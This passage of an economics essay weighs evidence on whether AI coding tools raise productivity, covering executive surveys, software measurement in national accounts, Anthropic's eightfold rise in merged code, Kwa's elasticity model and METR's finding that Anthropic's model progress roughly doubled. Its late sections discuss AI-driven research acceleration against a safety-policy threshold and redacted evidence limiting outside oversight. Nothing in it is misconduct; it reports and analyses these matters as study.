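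Lower hiring is a productivity gain only if the company's output holds up, and Raymond and Dillon did not measure output. Managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to make their engineers faster. If it didn't, the company saved on wages and produced less. The result also mostly concerns autocomplete and chat, not agents.

Danish records show a different result, though for chatbots rather than coding tools. aleximas summarises a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings, hours or wages. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no unusual change in hiring or total pay. Yet at companies that provided both chatbots and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. These workers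 may have overestimated the saving, or spent the time on something that affected neither their pay nor their employer's need for staff.

### What executives report

Finance executives can see revenue and payroll together, which most programmers can't. In *AI, productivity, and work*, introduced earlier, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 finance executives. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the answers date from November and December 2025 and that the median company had 118 employees.

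The survey measured productivity in two ways. The researchers asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025 and how much they expected AI to change it in 2026. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and used the answers to calculate an implied productivity gain. For example, if a company credits AI with 0.5% more revenue and 0.1% fewer staff, its implied gain is about 0.6%.

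| Average gain from AI | Executives' direct estimate | Implied by revenue and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For 2025, the direct estimate is three times the implied one, though the same people supplied both. The researchers think staff became more productive in 2025 and the extra sales follow a year later. They point out that the direct estimate for 2025 equals the implied gain expected for 2026, and that the two roughly match within each of four broad sectors.

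The other explanations for the lag fit the gap just as well. Executives may overrate how much faster their staff have become. Faster work in one department may not raise sales because another department holds it up. Or the company may be giving customers a better product at the same price, which would not raise revenue. Repeating the survey could help distinguish between these explanations. If revenue is merely late, executives looking back on 2026 should report changes in revenue and staff that imply a gain of about 1.8%. If they again report much less and expect the rest next year, it will seem more likely that they are too optimistic.

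The averages also don't show how few companies reported any effect. The median executive said AI had made little or no difference to output per worker in 2025. Implied gains were largest in finance, at about 0.8%, and were around 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and services that employ fewer graduates.

A larger survey found even less of an effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. But nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI regularly themselves, though average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

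Yotzov and colleagues report that executives were more hopeful about the next three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These answers are consistent, because 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is about 1.5% more output per person. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

Respondents in both surveys reported small effects so far and expected larger ones. Baslandze and colleagues say the surveys broadly agree, but the sizes of the effects differ widely. The American finance executives expected a gain of 3.0% in a single year, while respondents in the four-country survey expected less than half of that over three years. At least a quarter of the finance executives reported a gain of 1% or more in 2025, while only roughly one in ten respondents in the other survey reported any effect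 on jobs or productivity.

Some of the difference may come from the survey asking executives to choose from ranges. Baslandze and colleagues counted "1 to 5%" as 3%, so an executive who thought AI had helped by about 1% was counted as reporting 3%. The researchers repeated the calculation with the bottom and top of each range and still found a gap between the direct and implied gains, but the choice affects the size of both gains. They also left out executives who answered "not sure", who may have seen less benefit than the rest.

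### How far to trust executives' answers

The finance executives' predictions of their own companies' sales, prices, costs and wages a year ahead have closely matched the later results. But to answer the survey, they have to estimate what sales would have been without AI, which they can't look up the way they can look up last year's sales.

An effect of 0.6% is also tiny compared with a business's ordinary fluctuations. If a company's revenue grows by 7%, nobody can tell from the accounts whether AI contributed half a percentage point. Executives probably answer from a general impression, as METR's programmers did when they believed AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down. Those who chose to buy the tools also have a reason to think well of them.

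These weaknesses make the surveys poor evidence for a precise figure, but they are better evidence against a very large one. An executive might easily miss a gain of 1%, but if every employee produced 20% more, the company would have noticed much more output or many people with too little to do. Nine in ten executives noticed no effect, but programmers could still have made large gains, because the surveys cover all of a company's staff and programmers may do only a small share of the work.

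### Software that companies write for themselves

The effect of coding tools is particularly hard to measure in the national accounts, which add up everything the country produces. When a bank buys a program, statisticians can use the price it paid, but there is no price when the bank's own staff write the program. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calls this own-account software, which its *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) defines as software a business produces for its own use. BEA values it by adding up what it cost to make, mainly the programmers' pay, and counts the total as investment.

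When statisticians value a program at what it cost to write, AI can make a company look as though it has produced less. Suppose a retailer's programmers write a stock-control system for $1 million, and with AI they could write the same system in 40% fewer hours, for $0.6 million. Statisticians compare output over time by dividing spending by a price index, so the cheaper system counts as less output unless the index also falls by 40%.

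| | Without AI | With AI, index unchanged | With AI, index falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system | $1 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Price index | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Recorded output | $1 million | $0.6 million | $1 million |
| Hours worked | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded output per hour | 100 | 100 | 167 |

If the price index doesn't change, the accounts show 40% less software and no gain in productivity. If the index falls by 40%, they correctly show the same amount of software and a 67% rise in output per hour. If the retailer instead spends the full $1 million and gets two-thirds more software, the accounts omit all of the extra software when the index doesn't change.

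The price index is hard to measure accurately because in-house software has no observable price. In the late 1990s BEA built its index from pay and the cost of other inputs. Economists objected that such an index does not account for programmers becoming more productive. If pay rises by 3% and programmers write 3% more software, an index of costs rises by 3% and measured software output does not change.

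As of 2026, BEA still values in-house ("own-account") software at cost, but its price index for that software no longer simply follows costs. *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows the index falling from 95.9 in 2019 to 89.8 in 2023. Pay rose over those years, so an index based only on costs would have risen. The published index evidently includes some allowance for cheaper production.

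That allowance is far too small to capture a large saving from AI. The fall averaged 1.6% a year, and from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after Copilot's launch, the index rose slightly. If the index fell by 1.6% in the year the retailer's system became 40% cheaper, BEA would record output of $0.61 million instead of $0.6 million, missing almost the whole gain.

This error affects the official statistics much more than it affects studies of companies. The retailer's revenue per hour worked goes up because its sales haven't changed and it has paid for fewer hours. Some of the missing gain reaches the official figures later if the new system helps the retailer sell more.

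The error is also limited, because software is about 2% of US GDP and companies sell part of it at ordinary prices. Even if all of it were made in-house, and the true cost of making it fell by ten percentage points a year more than the index allowed, measured annual GDP growth would be only 0.2 points too low. Market prices for software may add a little to this error. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) notes that these prices have risen lately, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat the increase as inflation when customers are getting a better product, they again understate output.

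### An earlier argument about missing output

Economists have already had a long dispute about whether official statistics understated the benefits of digital technology. US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some people thought the slowdown was an illusion, because the statistics barely counted free services such as online search and social networks.

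Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested in four ways whether mismeasurement explained the slowdown, and found evidence against it each time. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, but no more in those that made or used a lot of information technology. Without the slowdown, US output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person, and even generous estimates of the value of free digital services were far below that. To account for even a modest part of the gap, the technology industries would have needed to grow several times as fast as recorded.

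Syverson's fourth test used the fact that national income and national output should be equal. If workers were earning wages for making things that companies gave away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. It did, but he found that the gap began before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

The test of size applies best to AI. If coding tools were adding a full percentage point a year to national productivity, and bad measurement of software were hiding all of it, software output would have to be growing 50 percentage points a year faster than the official figures show, because software is only 2% of the economy. Lines of code may have grown that fast, but releases and completed issues have not. Poor measurement of software could hide one or two tenths of a point a year, but not a full point.

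The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has valued in-house software at cost for decades. If this method understates the software's value by the same percentage every year, the growth rate is unchanged, so recent growth would look too low only if the cost of producing software has fallen faster since 2022.

Comparing income with output, however, would not show whether in-house software is undervalued. Statisticians count the programmers' pay as income and also use it to value the program, so the two sides match even if the program is worth ten times what it cost. Repeating the comparison between countries with data on coding tools would be useful. Syverson's paper concerned a slowdown in national statistics, so it has no bearing on other errors in studies of AI, such as unused licences and old data. He later co-wrote the theory of the J-curve, in which unrecorded investment temporarily distorts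 measured productivity, so he did not think the statistics were sound in every respect.

### The national figures in late 2026

US productivity is no longer growing slowly. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% between July and September, and by 2.4% over the whole year. The table below starts with that last figure and goes back in time. Its averages for the years up to 2015 come from Syverson.

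| Period | Average growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6% |
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |

The quarterly figure is much less impressive than it looks. The 4.9% is an annual rate, so productivity rose by about 1.2% in three months, and the annual rate for the previous quarter was only 2.1%. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the rate in manufacturing was just 0.3%.

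Revisions to official productivity figures are large enough on their own to hide any effect of coding tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1% for growth over the year, which later figures raised to 2.4%. Software is about 2% of GDP. If coding tools made all software work 30% more productive over three years and changed nothing else, national productivity would rise by 0.6%, or 0.2 points a year, which is less than the 0.3-point revision.

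The national accounts have no separate line for AI either. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, tried to estimate its effect indirectly from industry data. Their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs, but the result became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

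### Whether AI deserves the credit

Economists have interpreted the same figures very differently. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff had begun, and that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy moved on to the rising part of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Weeks later Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it did find gains of around 30% in two uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

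Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve expect AI to have large effects eventually, but judge that its effect on national productivity was still small in mid-2026. The recent improvement mostly began before generative AI had spread, so something else probably started it.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has moved between these positions. In March, as aleximas records, he agreed with Brynjolfsson that the figures were beginning to reflect AI. Productivity had grown 2.8% over the previous year and was 2.2% above official pre-pandemic forecasts. Year-over-year growth has since slowed to 2.4%, even though companies were adopting far more capable agents.

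By July he had put a rough number on AI's share, telling Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to productivity growth in total since 2019. The interview appears in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Productivity had grown by about 2.1% a year over that time, or roughly 14% altogether, so he was crediting AI with a small part of the growth.

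Furman also described three kinds of company. Some are less productive for now because they have hired staff to work out how to use AI, without results so far. Most haven't used it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. These were his impressions, not measurements, but they show how the average gain can be low even when some companies gain a lot. If productivity rose 10% at a tenth of companies, fell 2% at a fifth and didn't change at the rest, the average gain would be 0.6%.

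The same article quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who accepted that AI had raised productivity in some fields but denied that it explained the growth in the national figures. He calculated that total factor productivity contributed nothing to the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and then fell in 2026. Workers were therefore producing more because they had more equipment. Mihov was speaking before the strong third quarter, which may have changed the result for 2026.

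In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that AI was probably starting to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". He argued that AI had so far affected the economy mainly through demand, as companies spent heavily on data centres and people whose shares had risen spent more. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that these two kinds of spending had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

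That extra demand may itself be inflating the productivity figures. If GDP is 0.6% higher and only about 0.3% more people are working, output per worker is roughly 0.3% higher, provided hours haven't changed much. This can happen without anyone using an AI tool, just as a shop becomes more productive by the official measure when it serves more customers with the same staff. The boost is more than half the size of the contribution Furman had credited to AI in July, but it is temporary if the spending stops.

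## What the heaviest users show

If delay explains most of the gap, the organisations that adopted coding tools earliest and use them most should be gaining far more than the rest. AI developers are a natural place to check, because their engineers can use new models before anyone else can buy them. OpenAI's comparison of leading and typical customers is less useful, because it measured how much text the models produced rather than what the companies gained from it.

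### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as before agents arrived, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic divided the number of lines merged into its main code by the number of active contributors. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that an active contributor is anyone who had written code there in the previous twelve months. Because the figure is an average, a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output per person was flat until 2024 but already rising in 2025, so the difference matters only if the second baseline includes 2025.

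Most of the increase came within half a year. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Staff also got stronger models over those months, including Mythos Preview, which they used before outsiders could. Better tools therefore seem to have mattered more than extra practice, as they did for individual programmers on GitHub.

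Anthropic also changed its procedures, which makes the cause harder to isolate. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. Even so, Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. If people wrote all the rest, each contributor would be writing up to 1.6 times as much code as they used to merge in total, which is hard to believe if people have mostly stopped typing code. Anthropic says that some of the rest is Claude's work that isn't in the company's records, and some comes from other software that generates code.

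Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

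### From more code to more research

Kwa's July 2026 estimate that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their output comes from a model of how code contributes to research. It represents his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In its simplest version,

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, which is roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With eight times as much code and no change in other work, the result is √8, or about 2.8 times, as in the earlier example of documents and pull requests. The assumption about time matters a great deal. If coding took only 30% of researchers' time, the same formula would give a rise of 1.9 times.

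In that version, the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so researchers keep spending half their time on code. Kwa then tries other elasticities and lets researchers shift their time to whatever adds most to their output.

Like the ten-person software team described earlier, a researcher benefits from moving time saved on coding to other work. Suppose every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes half the researcher's day. If coding becomes instant, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects.

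The same example shows why Kwa thinks the elasticity can't be very low. Twice as many projects need only twice as much code, so this researcher would have no reason to write eight times as much. Anthropic's contributors did write eight times as much, so either extra code can partly replace other work or they are writing code they don't need.

For elasticities other than 1, the model links the rise in code to the rise in research output through two equations:

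U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

Here M is the increase in code, U is the increase in research output, g is how many times faster people write code per hour, and σ is the elasticity. Kwa sets M at 8 and works out the rest. The table gives some of his results. Its first row applies his equations to the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Increase in research output |
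|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Research output changes surprisingly little from row to row. If the elasticity is low, coding must have become so fast that researchers can spend nearly all their former coding time on other work. With a high elasticity, coding is only a few times faster, but researchers benefit by doing it for most of the day. The stability is partly a coincidence, because the result is least sensitive to the elasticity when the amount of code has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

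Kwa thinks it unlikely that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before, or that they spend less than 17% of their time coding. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. If it were 0.25, they would code for about seven minutes of an eight-hour day.

### Why the two elasticities differ

The two estimates describe different kinds of substitution. Demirer and colleagues studied programmers who had adopted autocomplete and measured how well extra code makes up for a shortage of effort at the next stage of software production. Kwa's elasticity describes how well code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's own work. A researcher who can't predict which of ten designs is best can have an agent build and test all ten, so code replaces some of the thinking. But more code is a poor replacement for checking whether a payment system is safe to release.

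Kwa's lower limit also depends on the extra code being useful. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that Kwa assumes researchers divide their time optimally, which may mean assuming that none of their code is wasted. If half of Anthropic's code is padding, the real increase is fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.25, people would then have to code 23 times as fast, which is just within what Kwa considers believable, though they would still spend only about 9% of their time coding. If the real increase is twofold or less, the argument gives no lower limit.

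The disagreement over elasticity matters less than whether people can change how they spend their time. Even at an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's model gives a 2.5-fold gain, because researchers shift their time to the work that limits their progress.

### Reasons the gain could be less than double

Kwa considers several reasons the true gain could be less than twofold. One is that AI may write more lines for the same function. He estimates that pull requests were 1.83 times as long with AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), based on ten participants in METR's early-2025 trial who had worked both with and without it. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, useful code would have risen only 4.4-fold.

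AI may also speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. In another version of Kwa's model, which assumes this, research output rises by 2.3 to 2.7 times, or by 1.8 to 2.1 times after also allowing for longer code. But Kwa doubts that length explains most of the eightfold rise, because Claude was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and he thinks the newer models are not much wordier.

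Researchers may also be writing code that barely helps their research. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If AI makes such code more than 20 times as fast to write, but the code is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code, a large increase in lines would be weak evidence of faster research. People may also spend more time on code because they enjoy working with agents.

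Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, gives these problems more weight. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, too small to support the case for a doubling. In the simplest version of the model, research output would then rise by about 60%.

Kwa's own central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, not counting any help AI gives with work other than coding. If that work also went 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

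### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

More research per person doesn't improve an AI company's models by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, in which progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. On these estimates, if each researcher produces 2.8 times as much and computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.8 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the eightfold increase in code.

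METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

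| Basis of the estimate | Pace of progress compared with March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark scores come from an index that combines many tests of capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than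 other developers do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's contribution. METR was confident that the acceleration wasn't simply the result of the company increasing its computing power faster, but it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

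Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence. If the staff were right, they were working about 12 times as fast while the company's models were improving only twice as fast. Overestimation could explain much of the difference. So could bottlenecks, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

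*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A bottleneck can make a gain smaller without stopping it from growing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how firm this conclusion is.

There is less evidence on OpenAI's engineers. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public code and asked AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built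 less or built it differently.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A single large project can show more clearly what the heaviest users get for their money. Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model for the work.

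*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's ordinary prices. At least two AI reviewers checked each agent's work, while Sumner watched for problems and corrected the instructions. The agents used Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, to see whether the new version behaved like the old one.

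Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is roughly 675 working days between them, about 60 times as many as the project took him. The saving in money was much smaller. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares the $165,000 AI bill to one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier American company, which is about a third of what three engineers would have earned.

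Even that saving is partly hypothetical, because Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand. The benefit is a better version of Bun, which fixes 128 bugs and runs about 2–5% faster. The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

Sumner merged the code after 11 days. Anthropic began using the new version inside Claude Code on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) found that by July 19 Bun still had no stable public release containing the rewrite. By then, the wait since the merge had lasted six times as long as the rewrite.

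### What carries over to ordinary companies

Kwa's model can also be applied to ordinary companies. Chen and Stratton found that companies produced 30% more code after adopting agents. In the simplest version of the model, this raises each engineer's output by 14% if engineers spend half their time coding, or by 8% if they spend 30% of their time coding. The 8% gain is within the range that Chen and Stratton's data on completed work allow. Anthropic's much larger gain may therefore come simply from producing far more code, rather than from being unusually good at turning code into results.

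Other companies may find it hard to increase their code as much. Gergely argues that repeating the Bun project requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the result. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself. A bank whose payment system has few tests and whose original programmers have left would first have to work out what the system is supposed to do.

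Sumner's project also cost far more than most companies spend on AI. The median firm in Kharazian's payment records spends $16.32 per employee a month. At that rate, a company would need about 10,000 employees to spend as much in a month as Sumner's agents cost in 11 days. Anthropic sells its models at a profit, so the project cost Anthropic less than an outside customer would have paid.

AI research also contains many tasks that suit agents. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. An agent gets its results at once on such a task, whereas a retailer may wait months to learn whether a new feature has increased sales. Anthropic reports that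 Claude still lags well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers because it sells the tools. It also has a reason to report small ones, since a doubling in the pace of its progress is a warning threshold in its safety policy. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the models.

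The business-software maker that ordered its engineers to double their output is a better guide for most companies. It had no models of its own, yet AI raised its merged pull requests by 1.5 to 2.09 times. That is much more than the 23% increase at Chen and Stratton's companies and much less than Anthropic's increase in code, although lines of code usually rise faster than pull requests.

The heaviest users have gained the most, as the delay explanation predicts. But they also have better models, more skilled staff and more suitable work, so their lead could be a selection effect. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's code per contributor had reached 2.5 times its old level, using models no better than those any company can now buy. If other companies are only late, those that use agents heavily should reach a similar level in the next year or two. If their code per contributor stays only about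 30% above its old level, the difference probably lies in their staff or their work.
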